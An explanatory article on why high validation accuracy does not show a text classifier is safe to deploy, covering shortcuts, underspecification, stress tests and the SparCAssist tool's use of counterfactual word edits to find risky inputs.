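# Testing text classifiers with counterfactual instances before deployment

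## Text classifiers and the usual check before deployment

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, online platforms to find abusive comments, and companies to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Before deploying a classifier, developers usually run it on examples kept back from its training and count how many it labels correctly. A high count can mislead, so researchers also change a few words of a real input and check whether the label changes. The edited copy is called a counterfactual instance. *SparCAssist* (Zhang, Setty and Anand, 2022) describes a tool that generates these copies, collects people's judgements of the classifier's output on them, and computes a risk score from those judgements.

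Classification tasks differ mainly in their labels. Spam detection labels messages as spam or not-spam, and a phrase such as "Dear Winner" is useful evidence. Toxicity detection identifies hate speech, harassment and other abuse. Sentiment analysis classifies a writer's attitude toward something, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate their tool on this task. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, use film reviews to introduce the subject because words like "awesome" and "pathetic" are strong evidence for the correct label.

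### Learning from labelled examples

A developer can write a classifier's rules by hand, such as a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, note that such rules are fragile when the data change, and that people struggle to foresee how words interact. A developer can also ask a large language model for the label. The most common method, they write, is supervised machine learning, in which people label a collection of texts and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring its outputs close to those labels. A text's reference label is the label that competent people would give it, and its predicted label is the classifier's output.

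Logistic regression is one of the simplest learned classifiers. Jurafsky and Martin apply it to a short movie review that begins with complaints and ends in praise. They reduce the review to six numbers, multiply each by a weight, and add the products and a constant called the bias.

| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
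| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Bias | | | 0.1 |
| Sum | | | 0.83 |

The sum z can be any number, so the classifier converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For z = 0.83, the predicted probability is 0.70 that the review is positive and 0.30 that it is negative. The classifier outputs "positive" when the probability of a positive review exceeds 0.5.

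Jurafsky and Martin call the 0.5 threshold itself the "decision boundary". Zhang and colleagues use the term for the division such a threshold creates between all possible inputs that receive one label and those that receive the other, which is the more useful sense for studying edited text. Changing a single word can move a text across this boundary. Replacing one of the reviewer's three positive words with a neutral one would lower the sum by 2.5 to −1.67, reduce the probability to about 0.16, and change the predicted label to negative. A change in the predicted label after an edit is called a flip.

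Training sets the weights using a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the review above, the loss is −log 0.70, or about 0.36, if the review is actually positive, and −log 0.30, or about 1.2, if it is negative. The loss is zero when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1.

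To reduce the loss, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step with only the first two features, 3 positive words and 2 negative ones, starting with both weights and the bias at zero. The predicted probability is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each weight's rate is the predicted probability minus the correct value (here 1, for positive), multiplied by the feature's value. The rates are −1.5 for the positive words, −1.0 for the negative words, and −0.5 for the bias. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.15 and 0.10 and the bias becomes 0.05. The probability rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.40.

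In this step, the count of negative words received a positive weight only because some negative words occurred in a positive review. The classifier needs further training on negative reviews with many such words to push that weight below zero. This kind of training adjusts the weight of every feature present in a text, whether or not it is related to the label, so the rest of the data has to correct any misleading weights.

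Gradients can also be computed for inputs. With the parameters held fixed, an input gradient measures how the loss would change if the numbers representing a particular word changed. SparCAssist uses input gradients in one of its two methods for choosing replacement words.

### Words as numbers, and models that fill in blanks

Six counts leave out most of a review. Neural networks, which have largely replaced classifiers built on hand-picked features, work from the text itself, which must first be converted to numbers. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token and that the network learned in training. The words "was" and "is" have different embeddings, and no word corresponds to the point halfway between them. As the text passes through the network's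 layers, each token's numbers change to reflect its neighbours. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models*, the token "bank" therefore ends up with different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about investments.

BERT, from Google, is the best-known network of this type. The smaller of the two versions presented in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. BERT is a masked language model, meaning a network that learns by filling in missing words. Its developers took about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. In the sentence "lunch was delicious", for example, the training program might replace "delicious" with a placeholder. The loss is again the negative logarithm of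 a probability, here the one the network gave to the hidden word. Because the placeholder never occurs in ordinary text, the program used it for only 80% of the picked tokens; it swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. This kind of training can use so much text because nobody has to label it.

Developers can turn a masked language model into a classifier by adding an output layer that converts the network's representation of a whole text into one probability per label, then continuing the training on labelled examples (fine-tuning). Testers can also use a masked language model to find words for fluent variants of a sentence. Given "the movie ___ awesome", the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the tester can choose one with a high probability.

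SparCAssist fills its blanks with words suggested by RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. To make RoBERTa, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's general design and fill-in-the-blank task but trained the model for longer and on more text, over 160 gigabytes compared with BERT's 16. They also dropped BERT's second training task, predicting whether one passage followed another. The user supplies the classifier under test, which is a separate model from RoBERTa.

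### Held-out data and accuracy

A classifier with millions of parameters can fit the peculiarities of its training examples, so its score on those examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Developers therefore divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets before they begin. They fit the parameters on the training set, then use the validation set, also called the development set, to compare versions of the classifier and choose settings such as the step size. They do not use the test set until the choice is final, because the chosen version's score tends to be too high on any data used to choose it.

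Devlin and colleagues followed this routine when they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a sentiment task with about 67,000 training examples. They tried four step sizes, kept the one that did best on the development set, and submitted the result to a server that scored it on the test set. The larger version labelled 94.9% of the test examples correctly and the smaller version 93.5%, compared with 93.2% for the best earlier system in their comparison. Test scores were already this high in 2018, when work on counterfactual instances was getting under way.

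Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. If a classifier correctly labels 940 of 1,000 held-out film reviews, its accuracy is 94%. Validation accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on held-out examples drawn from the same source as its training data. Strictly, the term refers to the score on a validation set, but here it also covers the score on a test set from that source, since the two are the same kind of measure.

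The 94% is an estimate, since another 1,000 reviews from the same source would give a slightly different count. For a random sample of this size, the usual margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. When there isn't enough labelled data for a large test set, developers can use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts and train ten classifiers, each leaving out a different part. They then test each classifier on the part it left out and average the ten scores.

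*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives "from the same source" a precise form, writing D for the probability distribution from which the training pairs of text and label come. D can be pictured as a process that produces reviews with their labels, such as a particular website over particular years together with the people who did the labelling. An example is in-distribution if it comes from D and out-of-distribution if it comes from some other distribution D′. When a developer shuffles one collection of reviews and sets 1,000 aside, both portions come from D, and validation accuracy estimates the probability that the predicted label matches the reference label on a new example from D. A restaurant review would be out-of-distribution for this classifier, and a film review from a site where people write differently might be too.

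### SparCAssist and the sentence "the movie was awesome"

Zijian Zhang, Vinay Setty and Avishek Anand presented SparCAssist at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, in Madrid in July 2022. All three belonged to the L3S Research Center in Germany, Setty also to the University of Stavanger and Anand also to Delft University of Technology. They built the tool to help developers decide whether a newly trained classifier is fit for deployment. They say developers decide this largely by rules of thumb, and that the standard checks rely heavily on validation and test scores. A developer who works from those scores naturally studies the 60 reviews that the classifier got wrong.

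Zhang and colleagues call an input risky if small changes that a person can readily understand lead to undesirable predictions. By this definition, any of the 940 correctly labelled reviews may also be risky. SparCAssist searches for such changes by replacing a few words until the label flips. People then decide whether the new label is wrong. The demonstration uses film reviews, but Zhang and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other language tasks, such as fact checking and question answering.

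In the opening example, a classifier labels the sentence "the movie was awesome" positive. When someone changes "was" to "is", the classifier labels "the movie is awesome" negative. Any competent reader would call both sentences positive, so the prediction has flipped while the reference label has stayed the same. The classifier gave "positive" a probability above 0.5 for the first sentence and below 0.5 for the second, so its decision boundary runs between two texts that differ in a single token.

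Zhang and colleagues see two faults in this flip. The classifier relies on a non-essential word, since the verb's tense has no bearing on whether the writer liked the film. It also lacks robustness, because an edit that should not matter changed the prediction. The pair of predictions shows the lack of robustness directly, but reliance on "was" is an inference about what produced them. The six-feature classifier described earlier could not fail in this way, because none of its features distinguishes "was" from "is", so it would give both sentences the same score. A neural network takes in every token, and only its training data can keep the verb from affecting its prediction. The example is hypothetical, and Zhang and colleagues use it to explain what their tool looks for.

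## Why high validation accuracy does not show that a classifier is safe

A classifier that labels "the movie was awesome" positive and "the movie is awesome" negative could still score 94% on held-out reviews. If nearly all the reviews in a collection use the past tense, nearly all the held-out ones do too, so the fault rarely causes an error during validation.

1. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a kind of text that is rare or absent in one set is rare or absent in the other.
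2. Several different rules can fit such data equally well, because they disagree mainly on texts that the data lack.
3. Training can produce any of these rules, including a shortcut, which is a rule that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task.
4. Texts in real use may include the kinds that the data lack.
5. Validation accuracy therefore cannot tell a classifier with a sound rule from one with a shortcut, although the two may behave very differently after deployment.

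Two classifiers can differ in accuracy by at most the share of texts they label differently. Suppose one classifier handles both tenses, another mislabels every present-tense review, and the two agree otherwise. If 5 of 1,000 held-out reviews are in the present tense, their accuracies differ by at most half a percentage point. A developer would hardly notice this difference, because the usual margin of error is 1.5 points. On a website where half the reviews are in the present tense, the accuracies could differ by 50 points.

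*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with similar accuracy on held-out data. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has many solutions, and 5 and 5 satisfies it as well as 9 and 1.

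Underspecification differs from an older explanation of failures in deployment, in which the shortcut does improve accuracy on the training source. For instance, a skin cancer classifier relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Using the marks raised accuracy on held-out images because they reflected the surgeons' judgement, but they would be missing when doctors needed the classifier's help to make that judgement. In such a case, every classifier trained for the highest accuracy will have the same fault. When the problem is underspecification, a sound rule would score just as well as the shortcut, and arbitrary details such as the random starting values of the parameters determine which one training produces.

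In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several copies of a network to answer questions about photographs, with a penalty that pushed the copies to use different features. Three of the copies gave the same answers on most training and validation examples but relied on different parts of the photographs. Teney et al. conclude that, without further assumptions, validation accuracy is no basis for choosing a model for use on data distributed differently from the training data.

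### "Sleeping", "tv" and "cat" in the SNLI dataset

SNLI is a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Its developers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

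The workers took shortcuts of their own. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words that occur unusually often under one label. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, log[p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))], which is zero when a word is equally common under every label. With three labels of about equal size, it reaches its maximum of about log 3, or 1.1, when a word occurs under one label only. (They also added 100 to every count, so that very rare words would not dominate the list.)

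The five words most strongly associated with contradiction included "sleeping", which appeared in 3.2% of the contradiction sentences in the training set, "cat" (1.3%) and "tv" (0.4%). A worker who needs a false sentence can write that someone is sleeping, since this contradicts almost any activity in a caption. Gururangan and colleagues attribute "cat" to the many photos of dogs. They do not explain "tv", but workers presumably wrote that people were watching television to contradict captions of photos showing people outdoors.

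These sentences are all labeled correctly, but the dataset contains too few sentences in which "sleeping" appears and is true. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of contradiction will usually be right on SNLI's test set, because the same kind of worker wrote it under the same instructions. It would fail on descriptions of people who are asleep.

To measure how much such clues help, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the captions. The task can't be done properly without both sentences, but this classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset collected in a similar way from several genres of text, it scored 53.9% on genres that were in the training data and 52.3% on genres that were not. The clues come from the way people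 wrote the sentences, so test data from a new genre still contain them if the data are collected in the same way.

They then took three of the best inference models of the time, which received both sentences, and scored them separately on the test examples that the half-blind classifier had got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The strongest of the three labelled 86.5% of the whole SNLI test set correctly, 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. A model that repeated the half-blind classifier's answers would have got every hard example wrong, so the three models had learned something about the relation between the sentences. But they had learned less than their overall scores suggested.

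A word's association with a label in the data does not prove that a trained model uses the word. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) checks this more directly by scoring each word's importance when it is left out. For a model trained on SNLI, "sleeping" scored extremely high in one contradiction about pets, while other words that the label depended on scored low. Replacing "pets" with "people", for example, could have changed the correct label to neutral. The researchers picked this example because it contained a suspect word, so it does not show how often the problem occurs, although most of the suspect words they checked also scored high.

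Removing the easy examples does not reliably close such a gap. If developers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed sentences, and the classifier can learn a new shortcut, that "no" rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### One hundred classifiers with the same accuracy

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested how much models with equal accuracy can differ. They trained the larger version of BERT from scratch five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI, again changing only the seed. This produced 100 classifiers with the same design and training data.

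The 100 classifiers had almost the same accuracy on MultiNLI's own test sets, ranging from 83.4% to 84.4% on familiar genres and from 83.8% to 84.7% on new ones. The researchers then ran them on stress tests, which are sets of inputs designed to expose particular weaknesses. One of these, HANS, tests whether a classifier assumes that a sentence follows from another if it repeats the same words. That assumption is usually correct in MultiNLI, but HANS includes pairs written to make it fail. Other tests alter existing examples, for instance by adding spelling errors or an empty phrase such as "and true is true".

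Accuracy varied much more on most stress tests than on the ordinary tests. The table gives the rank correlation between each stress test and validation accuracy on familiar genres. A correlation of 1 means the classifiers rank in the same order on both measures, and a value near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Stress test | Rank correlation with validation accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
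| Antonyms | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| HANS | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.28 |
| Negation | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.36 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.38 |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.56 |

Picking the most accurate of the 100 classifiers would barely have improved a developer's chance of getting one that did well on HANS or the word-overlap test. It would have helped somewhat with spelling errors. A classifier's rank on one stress test also poorly predicted its rank on most of the others, so passing one test would not have been strong evidence that the classifier was sound in general.

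These low correlations are limited evidence because all 100 classifiers score within one percentage point of each other on the ordinary test, so ranking them by accuracy provides little information. The experiment shows that equally accurate classifiers can behave differently, but it does not test whether a classifier with 90% accuracy does better on HANS than one with 70%.

The same study tested for gender shortcuts in models that score how similar two sentences are in meaning. It compared each model's score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and repeated this for many professions. It then measured how closely the differences correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. Across 100 models, that correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' agreement with human similarity scores stayed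 between 0.87 and 0.90. Models with a weak gender shortcut were about as good at the task as those with a strong one, so the shortcut was not necessary for accuracy.

Some of these differences began in pretraining, so a developer who downloads a pretrained model may inherit a weakness that did not come from the fine-tuning data. D'Amour and colleagues also propose the rule that stress test results for one trained model should not be applied to another with the same design. By that rule, a developer who retrains a classifier with a new seed needs to test it again, even if its accuracy has not changed.

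Some models newer than BERT do better on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI in the ordinary way. BERT scored about 52% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%, and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. BERT did better than RoBERTa on their second task, toxicity detection.

### A high average with a weak group

The toxicity data came from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for which of eight demographic identities they mention. Ravuru and Srivastava trained on about 269,000 comments and divided the test comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label. BERT labelled 92.6% of the test comments correctly on average but only 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa's accuracy in its worst group was 55.7%. Both worst-group figures are averages over three random seeds.

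Overall accuracy can stay high when a classifier fails on a small group of comments, because that group has little weight in the average. If comments that mention a particular identity make up 1% of the test set and the classifier's accuracy on them is 34 points below average, the overall score falls by about a third of a point. The classifier would do much worse on a forum where people discuss that identity every day. This problem does not depend on a new source of text, because the failing examples were already in the test set.

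A developer choosing by average accuracy would also have picked the wrong model. After the researchers retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced for suspected shortcuts, its average accuracy fell to 91.0%, but its accuracy on the worst group rose to 71.8%.

A classifier can perform poorly on a group for reasons other than a shortcut. The group's comments may be harder, or the training data may contain too few of them. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) describes a way to check. One model is trained normally and another with extra weight on small groups, which discourages the shortcut. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the second model's probability for the correct labels in the worst group to the first model's. A positive value means that the second model does better there, so the shortcut accounts for some of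 the difficulty. The value was 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI. This supports a shortcut as part of the explanation for the toxicity result, and is a reason to be cautious about attributing similar worst-group figures on MultiNLI to a shortcut.

### When the shortcut raises accuracy

In the experiments with 100 classifiers, those that learned better rules and those that learned worse ones had nearly the same accuracy. A classifier with a worse rule can also have higher accuracy. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* by planting shortcuts in text and comparing standard training with invariant risk minimization (IRM).

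Standard training pools all the examples and minimizes the average loss. IRM keeps them in separate groups, called environments, which might be different websites or years, and favours features whose relation to the label is the same in each. Suppose an irrelevant word agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that relies on the word and gives its predictions a probability of about 0.8 is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. IRM measures this mismatch. It multiplies the classifier's output scores by a number w, fixed at 1, and computes how fast the loss in each environment would change if w changed. Training minimizes

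the sum over environments e of R_e + λ (dR_e/dw)², taken at w = 1,

where R_e is the loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the classifier's confidence is right in every environment, each rate of change is zero and so is the penalty. Relying on the irrelevant word makes the penalty positive.

Grunenwald and colleagues used three datasets: Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and film plots labelled thriller or romance. A small pretrained network, DistilBERT, converted each text into 768 numbers, and training adjusted only a linear layer on top, so the two methods differed only in what they minimized. The researchers added a shortcut to each dataset in three ways. They inserted a token that depended on the label, used a hidden variable that influenced both the label and the inserted token, or selected texts so that some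 feature coincided with the label more often than usual. The shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between two training environments and was reversed in the out-of-distribution test.

Standard training was more accurate than IRM in-distribution in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but IRM was more accurate in all nine when the shortcut pointed the wrong way, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The table shows four of the nine combinations, including the extremes.

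| Dataset and origin of the shortcut | Standard, in distribution | IRM, in distribution | Standard, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots, token depends on label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| News, hidden common cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Film plots, hidden common cause | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Book reviews, selection of texts | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |

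In the first row's experiment, the inserted token agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other, so a classifier that used only the token would be right about 80% of the time. The researchers had changed 20% of the labels at random, so a classifier that identified every film's genre correctly would also be right about 80% of the time. Validation accuracy therefore could not distinguish the two classifiers. After the reversal, the token-only classifier would always be wrong. The standard classifier's accuracy was 14.7%, which suggests that it had learned nearly the same rule.

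A complete reversal is an extreme test because few deployed classifiers would face one. The researchers acknowledge that inserted tokens are a stand-in for the more diffuse shortcuts in natural text, and that a fully fine-tuned network might behave differently. They also ran two less artificial experiments. The first used real biographies, in which gender is associated with profession. They strengthened this association in the training data, reversed it in the test data, and trained classifiers to distinguish between pairs of professions. Average accuracy over ten pairs was 43.4% with standard training and 78.8% with IRM.

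The other experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews. In 5% of training cases, Morgan Freeman's name was paired mostly with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. The standard classifier labelled 75.9% of unedited test reviews correctly. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% when the name that matched the label was added, and fell to 57.4% with the other name. Under a strong IRM penalty, the three figures were 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. The names affected this classifier's accuracy much less, but it did worse on unedited reviews. Lower validation accuracy does not by itself show that a classifier has learned a sounder rule, and earlier studies that used naturally occurring environments found little or no advantage for IRM. These results show only that the more accurate of two classifiers can depend more on a shortcut.

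### Accuracy usually does rise together

All of this evidence comes from cases in which researchers were looking for failures. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied a much wider range of models. They trained more than 3,000, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and scored each on one test set from its training distribution and another from a different distribution. They plotted each model's two scores as a point, stretching both axes so that differences near 0% and 100% appeared larger, and found a surprisingly regular relation between the scores.

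On many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a later reconstruction of its test set, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation between models (R² = 0.995). Most other pairs in the main results, including one with satellite images from later years, had an R² of 0.94 or higher. Changing a model's size, length of training or amount of data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. On this evidence, a developer who improves validation accuracy can generally expect better results on other datasets too, and shortcuts would seem less of a threat than the hand-picked failures suggest.

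The data were all images or the positions of objects in images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a comparable test on text in *GLUE-X*, with 21 pretrained language models, eight tasks and 15 out-of-distribution datasets. They also found a roughly linear relation on most tasks. Sentiment analysis transferred especially well. The smaller BERT, trained on the film-review sentences of SST-2, averaged 89.4% on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, and the best model reached 94.7%, above the 92.4% for human annotators. A developer of a review classifier therefore has some reason to trust a high score, at least for other collections of reviews.

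The relation supports deployment less than it first appears to, because accuracy on new data can rise in a straight line with validation accuracy and still be far lower. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, every model lost accuracy outside its training distribution. The best one fell from an average score of 89.2 to 74.6 across the eight tasks, while people fell only from 87.1 to 80.1. Developers could use the line to predict the size of the drop, but to draw it they would first need several other models and labelled examples from the new source. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that try to predict out-of-distribution performance without new labels, and found that they fail on data whose subgroups have strong shortcuts, where a warning would be most useful.

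The linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also has exceptions. The clearest one that Miller and colleagues reported was on a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in the training data had accuracies from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on a new hospital. In Yang and colleagues' study, models with better in-distribution scores did worse elsewhere on one paraphrase task. They suspect that this was partly due to the small number of test examples.

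Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such inversions are more common than the earlier studies suggest. On a dataset of research papers, they trained models with several methods and ten random seeds and recorded accuracy after every pass through the training data. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy generally peaked at different points in training, and as one improved, the other declined. They also found an inverse pattern in another group's published results for three inference benchmarks. They attribute its absence elsewhere to the fact that most studies compare only finished models, often of similar kinds. In their own plots for the tissue images, the pattern disappeared when they kept only the models from a fixed point in training.

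Wrong labels in the training data are one cause of inversion. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) added random label errors to two image datasets that contained shortcuts. When they trained models until they fit every label, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The relation stayed positive when there were no added errors, or when training stopped before the models had memorized them. Their proof for linear classifiers suggests that this happens because memorizing a wrong label requires small weights on many irrelevant features. These weights do little harm on familiar data, but a change of source can shift many of the features at once, and the small effects add up. A larger dataset did not help, since at a fixed error rate it also contains more errors to memorize. The study did not test text, but text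 datasets meet both conditions, since people disagree about labels and a language model represents each text with hundreds of numbers, most of them irrelevant to any one task.

The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different decisions. The straight lines come from models whose accuracies are far apart, and they help a developer choose between a weak model and a strong one. A developer deciding about deployment usually has a few strong models with nearly equal scores. The line is little help at that stage, and the models can still behave very differently, as the 100 copies of BERT did.

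### What accuracy establishes

Validation accuracy is good evidence about one quantity, the share of new texts from the same source that a classifier will get wrong. If that share is too large, the developer can reject the classifier without further tests. When two classifiers' scores differ by many points, the more accurate one is usually the better choice, unless the data has a known shortcut.

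High validation accuracy does not show how often the classifier fails in a particular group, how well it will do on text from a different source, or whether its answers depend on words that should not matter. Accuracy also counts every error equally, but deployment risk depends on how much harm the errors do as well as how many there are. A toxicity classifier that wrongly blocks most harmless comments about one religion may do more damage than one that makes twice as many errors spread evenly.

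Checking these things requires other tests. A developer can break down the test set by group, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, if someone has labelled the groups and each has enough examples. The developer can also collect a second test set from another source, but this takes more work and reveals only the failures that the new texts trigger. D'Amour and colleagues describe a third approach, contrastive evaluation, in which the tester alters individual inputs in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. Examples include contrast sets, in which experts write the altered versions, and SparCAssist's counterfactual instances. An edit can produce a kind of text that the collection lacks, such as a present-tense copy of a past-tense review. Any difference in the output must come from the words that the tester changed.

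## What a counterfactual instance is

A counterfactual instance is a copy of a real input with a few words changed. To test a classifier with one, a tester compares the classifier's prediction for the copy with the copy's reference label. Without that label, the tester could see whether the edit changed the prediction, but not whether it should have.

The name comes from philosophy, where a counterfactual is a statement of the form "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case". As Freiesleben (2020) recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, computer scientists borrowed an account by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On that account, the statement is true if Q holds in the possible world most like ours in which S holds. A tester can quickly check a counterfactual such as "If the review had said 'is', the classifier would have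 labelled it negative" by running the classifier on the edited sentence.

Zhang and colleagues require that the copy replace as few tokens as possible and that it be plausible and meaningful. They call a text plausible if a reader would believe a person wrote or thought of it. They do not define "meaningful" separately, but it presumably rules out fluent nonsense such as "the movie was Tuesday".

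Replacing few words makes it easier to tell what caused a flip. Freiesleben gives the example of a rejected loan application that would have been approved with a higher salary alone. A copy that changes both salary and gender would also be approved, so gender would look like a cause even if the model ignores it. Similarly, if changing "the movie was awesome" to "the film is awesome" flips the prediction, either replacement could be responsible, or the flip might need both.

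The second condition excludes text that nobody would submit. *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) starts from the sentence "I loved how the police helped me solve my case", which a classifier labels positive. Deleting words can make the prediction negative but leaves fragments such as "I how the solve case". Replacing "loved" with "hated" gives a normal sentence. The two conditions can conflict. Changing "actor" to "actors" in "the actor was superb" takes one replacement, but keeping the sentence grammatical takes a second, from "was" to "were".

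### Two correct answers and two failures

An edit may change the reference label, the prediction, both, or neither. These are the four possible outcomes if there are only two labels and the classifier was right about the original text.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label stays the same | Correct: "movie" becomes "film" and the prediction stays positive | Failure, a different answer although nothing relevant changed: "was" becomes "is" and the prediction turns negative |
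| Reference label changes | Failure, the same answer although something relevant changed: "love" becomes "hate" and the prediction stays positive | Correct: "love" becomes "hate" and the prediction turns negative |

Zhang and colleagues use "I love this movie" to show that a changed prediction is not always an error. Replacing "love" with "hate" should make the prediction negative, so that change adds nothing to the risk score. If the prediction becomes negative when "movie" is replaced with "film", people will disagree with it and the score rises.

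The table does not apply if the classifier was wrong about the original. Suppose it had labelled "I love this movie" negative. If it then labels "I love this film" positive, the prediction has changed even though the meaning has not, but the new label is correct. The tester therefore has to compare the second prediction with the copy's reference label, not just check whether the prediction changed.

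SparCAssist looks only for edits that change the classifier's label, so it can reveal cases where the label changes even though nothing relevant in the text did. It is not designed to find cases where the label should change but doesn't, such as when a classifier still labels a review positive after "hate" has replaced "love".

Current language models still give different answers when only the wording changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on several paraphrases of each question, which are larger edits than SparCAssist makes. Paraphrasing changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions, and models gave conflicting answers within up to 47% of the paraphrase sets.

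### Sarcasm, mixed reviews and bad grammar

The same replacement can change the reference label of one sentence but not another. "I just love paying to watch two hours of adverts" is a complaint, and it is still a complaint if "hate" replaces "love". A classifier that labels the original positive and the edited copy negative has changed its prediction even though the reference label stayed the same. However, its error is on the original sentence, and its label for the copy is correct.

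Sarcasm can also change the reference label with very little editing. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, 2019). One worker turned praise for a film's "deep and realistic view" into mockery, partly by putting quotation marks around both adjectives and adding "(who are they kidding?)". A tester who assumed that small edits preserve the label would give this copy the wrong one.

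A mixed review may have no clear reference label. Readers could disagree about how to label "the acting was superb but the plot was dull", both before and after "slow" replaces "dull". Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label because even experts cannot agree on one. If the classifier's label changes on such a review, that is weak evidence of a fault, since either label is defensible.

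An ungrammatical edit has a correct label only if readers can still understand the text. Readers would take "the movie were awesome" as praise, so its reference label is positive and a negative prediction is wrong. "I how the solve case" has no correct label, so no prediction for it can be wrong. Whether a sentence like "the movie were awesome" is plausible depends on where the classifier will be used. Robeer and colleagues point out that realistic tweets and realistic film reviews differ in grammatical correctness.

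### Related terms

Researchers have several names for edited inputs, which differ mainly in what the edit has to change and what the result is for.

| Term | What the edit has to change | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual instance | A few words of a real input | Testing a classifier |
| Adversarial example | The prediction, but not the reference label | Fooling a classifier or exposing a weakness |
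| Counterfactual explanation | The prediction | Explaining one decision |
| Contrast set | Usually the reference label | Testing a classifier |
| Counterfactually augmented data | The reference label | Training a classifier |

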